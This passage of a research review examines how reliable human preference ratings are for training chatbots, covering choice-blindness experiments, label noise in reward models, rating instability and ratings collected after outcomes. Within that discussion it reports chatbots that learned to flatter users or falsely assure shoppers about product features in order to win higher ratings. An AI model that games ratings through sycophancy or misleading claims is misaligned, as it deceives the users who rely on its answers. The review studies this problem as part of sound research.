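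In 20% of votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any clinical criterion. The clinician must have chosen it for some other reason, perhaps because it was better organised, and a safety score can't show whether that was a good reason. Even a perfect answer key could only show that she had missed a wrong dose. If two answers give the same correct dose and she prefers the longer one, the key can't show whether she would still prefer it after a month of reading such answers between patients.

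The same limit applies to the programmers who were misled by polite, textbook-style explanations. Kabir and colleagues talked to them afterwards about the errors they had missed, but did not report asking them to choose again. The programmers would presumably have rejected the wrong answers, but they might still have liked the style.

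## Reading traces, repeated ratings and swapped choices

When there is no answer key, researchers can still record how a rater reaches a choice, or ask her to choose again and see whether her answer changes. They need to repeat the question if they are studying considered judgements, because some choices change even when nobody has given the rater a reason to reconsider.

### How much raters read

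A rater who stops reading halfway through an answer can still see how long it is, but can miss a mistake near the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how much people read by blurring all the text on the screen except a small area around the mouse pointer. Their 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, had to move the mouse along the lines to read them. Each participant compared ten pairs of chatbot responses and picked the more helpful one in each, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The team counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

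By that measure, participants read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Nobody would be expected to reach 100%, since readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". It is more telling that the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses. Participants also skipped more words in the response they rejected, 21.71 on average against 15.63 in the one they chose. (These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping, because 45% of an average response would be about 60 words.)

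The team suspects that raters often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Stopping early is reasonable if the response starts with a misreading of the question, but riskier if it ends with an important warning or if its second half is padding that the rater accepts without reading.

Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often from the response they went on to choose. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Raters who disagreed switched back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Both groups read about the same share of the words.

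Slow reading is therefore a poor sign of a reliable judgement, probably because close pairs make people both slower and more likely to disagree. This doesn't mean extra time makes judgements worse. Raters can agree and still be wrong, since three who all stop at the same paragraph can miss the same error. The blurred screen may also have changed how people read. Some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down, while others felt it helped them focus.

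### Explaining a choice they did not make

Raters can fail to notice when someone reverses their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and an experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu (2026) tried this with AI responses in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs. After ten of these choices, Wu asked them to explain their decision on a new page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In four of the ten cases, this was the response they had rejected.

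Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had chosen an answer about Venus and its association with the Devil, but after the swap praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the choices meant nothing. Wu had language models sort the explanations by what they referred to, and checked the results by hand:

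| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---:|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations fitted the participant's real choice, as if they had written from memory without looking closely at the page. Only about a fifth clearly defended the response the participant had not chosen. Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation by the end.

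Someone can also choose an answer for a good reason and quickly forget which answer they chose. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often their choices would have changed. It does show that a sensible explanation written afterwards is weak evidence that the person made that choice or made it for the reason given.

### Training on unreliable labels

Wu also tested how far unreliable choices would harm a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained two small reward models on the result. This test did not use the 50 participants' labels.

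For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy hardly changed. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model picked the response people had preferred only 4.5 percentage points less often than with the original labels. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

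Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response A, and a share $s$ of the labels is reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.16$, $p'$ is about 0.77. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead falls by nearly half, from 2.20 to 1.22, but A is still ahead. Random errors mainly lower a reward model's confidence in the right ranking. They remove the ranking only when half the labels are wrong.

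Errors do more damage when they fall on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23%. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm real raters would do. They probably do waver most on close pairs, but they would get perhaps half of them wrong, whereas Wu reversed every one.

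Reversing 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29. At least in these small models, raters' random errors could make the rewards favor long answers more strongly than the raters themselves do.

Using language models as judges doesn't avoid the problem of unstable choices. Nine of the 15 models Wu tested nearly always objected when told they had chosen the other response. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and urged them to reconsider it, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

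### Ratings that express no preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave largely unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues used the term for one of four kinds of rating of AI outputs, and looked for examples in the PRISM dataset. They found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange with the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on PRISM's 100-point scale.

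| Category | What the rating reflects | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the rater has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that just repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
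| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These numbers don't show how common each category is among ratings in general, because the team looked only at inconsistent ratings, where stable preferences would rarely turn up. The sorting also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They didn't think so for greetings, which helps explain why they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

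A broader count in the same paper is less reliable. Raters gave inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar PRISM exchanges, or 20%. But in 71 of those 136 pairs, the two responses differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell the categories apart. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or ask about related items to see whether the answers are consistent. An answer that changes when the item is repeated suggests a non-attitude, while one that changes when the item is reworded suggests a constructed preference. Either change is only weak evidence, since it could also happen because the rater is tired.

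They tried the second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Two of the requests asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored them 100 and 0. Across three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

A rater can also pass all four tests without judging what the researchers had in mind. Someone who always votes for the longer response will be perfectly consistent.

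### What a consistency filter removes

A developer may want to reduce noise in the ratings by filtering out the less consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms.

The filter didn't use repeated ratings. The team grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

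$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random group of her scores}}$$

They then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

Suppose one rater, Anna, gives every request about weapons a 90 and every request about privacy a 20. Another rater, Ben, reads each request closely and gives scores of 20, 50 and 90 within both themes, because some requests are much worse than others. Anna's ratio is zero and Ben's is about one, so the filter keeps Anna and removes Ben, though he may be the more careful judge.

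The filter also removes more of the lenient raters. Some may have been careless, but others may think that answering these requests does little harm. Removing them makes the verdicts stricter without showing that the stricter raters are right. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. An appendix reports that, in simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to count both sets of changes. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would also have changed some verdicts.

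### The same choice, days apart

The best evidence on how people answer when questions are simply repeated comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order varied. They changed about 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial cases.

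A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed in factors such as how many years they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

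The chance that two of a person's answers differ is higher than this. If someone departs from her usual answer with probability $q$, two independent answers differ with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

This gives about 11% for $q = 0.06$ and 32% for $q = 0.20$. These rates are higher than $q$ because either the first or the second answer can be the unusual one. In a study that asks each question only twice, answers should flip at this higher rate.

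Some changes may have been improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. An AI system should presumably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

These rates are only a rough guide for chatbot ratings. A table of facts about two patients is very different from two pages of prose, and decisions about patients have higher stakes. Most of the 1,410 participants did not complete three sessions with valid answers, and those who did were probably more careful than average.

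### When scores contradict choices

A second judgement can also differ because the researcher asks for it in another form. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between the same responses in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the response with the higher score did not match the direct choice.

The 58% mismatch rate includes more than reversed preferences, because there were three possible results, including "equal", and only an exact match counted as consistent. Two scores of 6 followed by a vote for the first response counted as a contradiction, though the rater may have had a slight preference that the scale was too coarse to show. For comparison, picking among the three results at random would produce a mismatch 67% of the time.

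Some mismatches would have occurred even without a change of format. When everyone chose between pairs, one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the person or only the majority said "equal".

Still, the format seems to have had some effect. In the examples the team examined, people gave higher scores to detailed responses but preferred accurate ones when comparing two, which fits the idea that accuracy is easier to judge side by side. The format also influenced which model looked best. Two systems picked responses using reward models, one trained on choices and the other on scores. When people chose between responses, the first system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people gave scores, the first system's advantage was 4 points and the second's was 5.

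A study of reflection should use the same response format before and after participants reflect. If participants vote at first and later give a score out of seven, some will appear to change their minds because the format changed.

### Subtracting the plain retest

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people still prefer long answers after reflection. She collects 200 choices between a longer and a shorter answer and randomly divides them into two groups of 100. A week later, raters see the first group's pairs again with the original instructions. For the second group's pairs, they also get time to check the claims and consider what they need. Suppose raters change 18 choices in the first group and 30 in the second.

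If she had run only the second group, she might have reported that reflection changed 30% of choices. But about 18 of those would probably have flipped anyway:

$$\frac{30}{100} - \frac{18}{100} = 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

Only about 12 of the 30 flips can be attributed to reflection, and she can't tell which 12. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 24 points with 100 choices in each group. It would run from about 6 to 18 points with 400 choices in each group and the same flip rates.

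The number of opinions that changed may be higher than 12, because random error can also hide a change of mind. Let $r$ be the flip rate on the plain retest and $c$ the share of opinions that reflection really changes. If errors are equally likely whether or not an opinion has changed, the share of choices that flip after reflection is

$$(1-c)r + c(1-r) = r + c(1-2r)$$

Setting this to 0.30 with $r = 0.18$ gives $c \approx 0.19$. The calculation assumes that reflection leaves random error unchanged. If checking the claims makes people answer more consistently, random error caused fewer of the 30 flips and reflection caused more.

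The retest group needs the same delay, the same format and enough distance from the first choice that people don't repeat an answer they remember. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, and preferably a separate session. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with a $5,000 budget would add $250. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to judge an individual precisely, because someone who reverses their choice 18% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from one to seven of 20 repeats.

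Counting flips doesn't reveal whether people went off long answers, so the researcher also has to compare directions:

| | Flips to the shorter answer | Flips to the longer answer | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain retest | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| After reflection | 22 | 8 | 14 towards shorter |

Here, reflection shifted a net 14 choices per 100 towards the shorter answer. If the 30 flips had split evenly, reflection would have produced just as many extra changes without weakening the overall preference for length.

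Changed choices in a plain retest don't always split evenly. We would expect the 9 to 9 result if raters had first chosen the longer answer in 50 of the 100 pairs. If they had instead chosen it in 80, and 18% of choices of either kind flipped at random, about 14 would flip to the shorter answer and only 4 to the longer one, because there were more long choices to flip. A researcher without a retest group would see a net change of about 10 towards shorter answers and could easily mistake it for the effect of reflection.

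## What people say they want and what they rate highly

A person can rate responses consistently and still not give high ratings to what she says she wants. The PRISM dataset contains stated priorities and ratings from the same people, so researchers can compare the two.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before talking to any of the study's models, participants used sliders to rate the importance of attributes such as being factual, fluent, safe, helpful and creative, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's own values.

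Participants then held about six conversations each, some on controversial subjects. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on PRISM's 100-point scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated at the start.

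### Features the survey left out

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to find out which features of an answer went with a higher rating. They analysed 29,347 answers from 1,396 participants, and compared only answers that the same person had received to the same message. Their model was

$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

where $s_{cj}$ is the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$, $\alpha_c$ is the general level of ratings in that conversation, and $x_{cjk}$ is how much of feature $k$ the answer has. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ allow for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Each weight $\beta_k$ is the number of rating points that go with one standard deviation more of a feature:

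| Feature | Attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---:|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |

Text measures of the seven attributes in the survey explained no more of the variation in ratings than five features the survey left out, including length, formatting and refusal language. Neither group explained much. The model that wrote the answer and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%.

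The length result agrees with the arena estimates, and it is similarly unclear whether people were rewarding extra content. It also comes from much shorter answers. Kirk's team had told the models to keep to 50 words, and the median answer had 57. Someone who prefers 70 words to 40 may just want a complete answer, and might not prefer 700 words to 400.

### Three ways to measure factuality

To test whether people rewarded their own priorities, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

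$$\text{weight}_{ik} = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is how important participant $i$ considers attribute $k$ compared with the other six. If $\gamma_k$ is above zero, people who consider attribute $k$ more important also reward it more in their ratings.

The result depends on how one measures an attribute such as factuality. The team's simplest measure was a text proxy, a single feature that a computer can calculate. For factuality, the proxy was how many numbers and capitalised words appeared per 100 words.

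Their lens composite combined all 12 text features, giving more weight to those that best predicted participants' judgements of the attribute. It is named after the lens model of judgement, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical decisions in 1955. In this model, people can't observe a quality directly and have to infer it from cues. The television shopper can't see whether an answer is accurate, so she goes by its length, confidently stated figures or named sources.

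The third measure, a model profile, ignored the particular answer. It was other participants' average judgement of how factual the model's answers had been, based on the answers they had rated highest. The table shows the average $\gamma$ across all seven attributes when the team tested the three measures together:

| Measure | Average $\gamma$ | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
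| Lens composite | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Model profile | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

Stated priorities matched ratings when the team used model profiles, but not when they used text proxies. Results for the lens composites fell in between and weren't clearly different from either.

The text proxies probably failed because most of them had little to do with what participants noticed. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, but answers with more numbers and capitalised words hardly did. Phrases such as "consult a professional" had almost no link to how safe an answer seemed. Someone who cares about safety can therefore give high ratings to answers they consider safe without favouring those phrases.

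Even with model profiles, the match was loose, since 0.85 is less than one point on a 100-point scale. Model profiles also measure how factual a model seems, which may differ from how often it is right. The shopper's top mark for the false 8K claim could therefore fit her priority if other people found the chatbot factual.

### Asking for shorter answers

Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length, including complaints that an answer was too long or needed more detail. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

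The team scored each participant by the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which she asked for longer ones. A score of 1 rather than 0 predicted that the weight she gave length would be about 6.2 rating points lower. The average weight was 5.56, so someone who always asked for shorter answers should not reward length at all. Hardly anyone was that consistent, and a one-standard-deviation difference in the score lowered the predicted weight by only 0.78 points. The link remained when the team used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing the ratings they had just given.

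Participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. This isn't very surprising, because none of the sliders was about length. Someone who puts factuality first might want one well-checked sentence or a page of evidence. A fairer comparison would include a slider for brevity in the original survey.

The team found one link it had not predicted when it used the raw slider scores instead of relative priorities. People who thought it important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less.

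The search rules also missed roughly four in five of the requests that a human reader would have found, and about a quarter of the requests they flagged were false alarms. The link with length could therefore be stronger or weaker than these figures suggest.

### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and showed them the short descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, although daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. Given the option, 47% edited their description, mostly making small changes.

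Asking people to approve their old descriptions probably overstates how stable their priorities are. In Wu's experiment, most people accepted choices they had never made. A stricter test would have participants write a new description before seeing the old one.

The team also tested whether the 2023 ratings could still produce a chatbot that these people liked. They trained one small model on everyone's ratings and another that adapted to each participant's own ratings as well. Participants compared these with the original model and with a model that received a written description of them, without knowing which was which. They chose among the first answers as follows:

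| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---:|
| Trained on ratings and adapted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

The old ratings were still useful, but most of the benefit came from pooling them. After full conversations, participants rated the individually adapted model only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's ratings.

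The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against using stated preferences. Some of the descriptions contained only demographic details, such as age and employment. The models that received descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, which accounts for much of their disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues add that larger, more recent models would probably make better use of the descriptions.

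The two models trained on ratings were also more sycophantic, as judged by GPT-5.4, and participants rated sycophantic answers higher even after the team controlled for length. Presumably few people would ask for flattery in a survey. But participants rewarded specific, tailored answers about twice as strongly as sycophantic ones, so their ratings also reflected a quality they might well have asked for.

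### Predicting someone's next choice

In PRISM, adding a participant's stated priorities to a model did not detectably improve its predictions of which of two answers she would rate higher. If those priorities describe what she rewards, they should have helped. Without any personal information, the model was correct 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information, her feedback from other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model added 1.11 points.

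People differ in what they want. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 tends to prefer the shorter answer. But six conversations per participant are too few to identify these people. When the team estimated each participant's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

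Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, collected more choices from fewer people. Sixty readers answered a survey about their tastes, such as how much they cared about richly drawn characters or an original style. They then chose the extract they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy. Methods that used the survey answers were between 50% and 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

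The survey answers may be more useful than this comparison suggests. The team trained the more accurate model in ten rounds and kept the round that did best on the test pairs, which favours rounds that scored well by chance. A simpler method without this selection was right about 62% of the time when it learned from a reader's own choices. A language model that saw only the survey answers and demographic details did as well (61%) as one that received a profile based on 90 choices. Much of either language model's accuracy could come from tastes that most readers share, so the study doesn't show how much the survey revealed about individuals.

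### Four explanations for a mismatch

Poor measurement is the explanation with the clearest support for the gap between what people say they want and what they rate highly. The same stated priorities and ratings seemed unrelated when analyzed with text proxies but related when analyzed with model profiles. Chung's team similarly suspects that its survey questions may have missed what readers respond to in an actual text.

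General quality and averaging could make the match with model profiles look better than it is. Models that seemed factual also tended to seem fluent and helpful, so people might have preferred better models overall. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The average $\gamma$ fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so general quality can't be the whole explanation. But a profile averages many people's judgements, which removes much of the noise in any one of them. Profiles may have worked better for that reason rather than because they were closer to what people meant by "factual".

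Participants gave length more weight when they had written a longer message or chosen a controversial topic. Someone can consistently want a long answer about immigration policy and a short one about the capital of France, but a single slider can't record both preferences.

Poor self-knowledge is the hardest explanation to test. Psychologists usually study it by estimating from many judgements how much weight a person gives each cue, then comparing that with the weight she says she gives it. The two tend to agree only partly, perhaps because people give reasons that sound plausible, as in the jam experiment.

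The reasons PRISM participants gave are consistent with this account. When they said an attribute had influenced their choice, they had usually also rated the answer highly on that attribute, but their reasons had little relation to measurable features such as length. A participant may sincerely say she chose an answer because it was informative, without noticing that its length made it seem so. The evidence is limited because participants rated the answer's attributes and the influence of those attributes on their choice together, in similar words.

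People who answer consistently don't necessarily understand their choices better. Keswani and colleagues also asked participants in their kidney study how important each fact about the patients was, then compared each participant's ranking of the facts with the ranking their choices implied. The gap between the two rankings did not differ significantly between people with stable and unstable answers.

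Some PRISM participants seemed to know what response length they preferred, since their requests matched their later ratings. Poor self-knowledge may explain part of the mismatch in other cases, but these studies can't show how much.

### A stated priority can be a quick answer too

When a stated priority conflicts with a rating, the priority isn't necessarily the more considered judgement. PRISM participants set their sliders only once, before they had seen any of the models' answers. *Alignment Revisited* notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. The sliders also let people call everything important. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100, and nobody had to decide how much detail to give up for a shorter answer.

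Suppose the shopper says that brevity matters most to her, then gives her highest rating to a longer answer that mentions a television's short warranty. She may have learned from that answer that she wants more detail than she thought. If so, her rating is closer to her considered judgement than her slider setting was. To find out, a researcher would have to show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to change the rating or the setting.

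## Ratings compared with later ratings and later outcomes

To find out which judgement someone stands by, researchers can let her use a response and then ask her to rate it again. They have tried this with people shopping in an imaginary store and with chatbot users doing their ordinary work. Others have given people an agreeable chatbot, asked how much they liked it, and measured how it affected their plans or relationships.

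### Ratings as forecasts

The shopper's first rating was a forecast that the chatbot had inflated. Liang and colleagues contrast the value she expected with one that doesn't depend on her beliefs. In simplified notation, the two are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

The state of the world, $s$, includes whether the set has 8K, and $U(s)$ is how good the result is for her. Her state of mind after the conversation is $z$, and $b(z)$ is what she then believes about the world. $P$ is a separate prediction that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

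Suppose $U$ is 1 if the set has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Before the conversation, she thinks the chances are even, so the foresight value is 0. The chatbot's false assurance raises her confidence that the set has 8K to 95%, and the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The set lacks 8K, so if $P$ is accurate, the hindsight value of buying it is −1 however confident she feels. The chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to buy a different set or none.

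$P$ can come from a language model that predicts what will happen. Some predictions will be wrong, but what the chatbot tells the customer doesn't affect them, so misleading her doesn't improve the predicted outcome. The rater still remembers the conversation, though, so a charming chatbot might get a slightly higher rating.

It also matters how long the rater waits. According to Liang and colleagues, whatever happens after the rating can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

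$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of time steps the rater has seen, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and benefits run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10.

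### Training on simulated outcomes

Collecting real outcomes would be slow, and it would mean letting people make bad purchases for the sake of the data. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead, with a large language model playing the customer:

1. The customer has a fixed requirement, such as 8K, and talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three items or nothing.
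3. A language model simulates the result and tells the customer, for example, that the item lacks the required feature.
4. The customer says which shop gave the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

As a baseline, they trained other chatbots without the third step. The three tasks covered shopping, restaurants and online courses, and each had 10,000 comparisons for training.

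Each shopping trip scored −1 if the item failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item. With immediate feedback, one small chatbot's average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. With simulated outcomes, the customers' average score was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, less accurate model supplied the outcomes, which supports the argument that the predictions needn't be very accurate.

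The method can still reward a misleading answer. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got the racks. Partial hindsight doesn't include information about the items a customer didn't buy, so this customer would be satisfied and never learn about the cheaper one.

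### Shoppers who learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people from Prolific across ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read pre-written answers, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the study used to measure regret.

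| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers' score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so those ratings gave no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings also had no detectable correlation with how well their purchases turned out.

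Simply asking twice probably didn't cause the drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because the other group also answered twice and its average hardly moved. But that group mostly got good news, which could have offset a small decline from being asked twice.

The task was artificial. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, spent no money of their own, and never used what they bought. The researchers had told them which feature they needed, so participants who then learned that their item lacked it were almost certain to change their ratings. They had new information but no extra time to think. The drop in ratings therefore shows how often the chatbot had led people to the wrong item. It doesn't show whether they would later have lowered their ratings of accurate answers that were long or well formatted.

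### Asking again after an email arrives

BITE, a browser tool built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, checks users' email for signs of an outcome, because in everyday use nobody tells the researcher when one has arrived. When a user finishes a chatbot conversation about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE prompts her for ratings on a five-point scale. It then checks the emails she opens in Gmail for any on the same topic with similar wording. If it finds one, it shows her the old conversation and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently.

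To compare the words, it calculates

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the conversation and the email. The numerator counts the words they share and the denominator counts all the words in either. BITE asks again if $J$ is above 0.5, which is hard to reach when one text is much longer. If a conversation has 300 different words and an email has 100, $J$ can't exceed 0.33, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. Long answers may therefore have had less chance of a second rating, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to know whether people still like them later.

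Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Every row moved in the unfavourable direction, since a rise in harmfulness is bad. Only trust passed the usual threshold of .05, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues report no correction for running five tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be

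$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

A standard correction would require a p-value below .01, and .045 is well short of that.

The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the counts. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 71 pairs and rose in three. If the pairs were independent, that would be strong evidence of a decline, yet the p-value is above .1. The tests may have used one average per participant, which would be a sensible way to treat many ratings from the same person but would leave only eight data points.

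The study also had no comparison group that simply rated again, so it can't separate reconsideration from ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency alone could produce mostly downward changes if the first ratings were high, because a rating of five can only fall. The wording of the follow-up may have added to the changes by inviting people to revise their answers.

Homework and assignments made up 69% of the captured conversations. An email about an assignment might arrive before the student has used the answer or received a mark, and BITE can't detect when this happens. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the email as a stand-in for an outcome, with no guarantee that the person acted on the advice.

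The interviews support the method better than the p-values do. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after a colleague told her the policy had been repealed and she confirmed this elsewhere. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project, then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third found a recipe confusing once she started cooking and needed help from YouTube. She hadn't rated that conversation in BITE, but her experience suggests that clarity ratings never went up partly because instructions can seem clear until someone has to follow them.

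The repeated questions also affected how participants judged. The woman with the recipe said the questions had made her more aware that the chatbot tended to affirm whatever she said, and that she now took its feedback less seriously. The study may therefore have made her later ratings harsher.

A larger study could keep BITE's main advantage, that people judge answers to their own questions, and add a group that simply rates the same answers twice. It could also have some participants wait to give their second rating until they had acted on the advice. Even then, hindsight bias, the tendency to think one should have seen a result coming, could lower the ratings after a bad outcome.

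### Advice that takes the user's side

Some advice has no clear outcome. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may never find out. Researchers who study sycophancy therefore tend to measure how much people like the advice separately from its consequences, and to compare people who received different kinds of advice.

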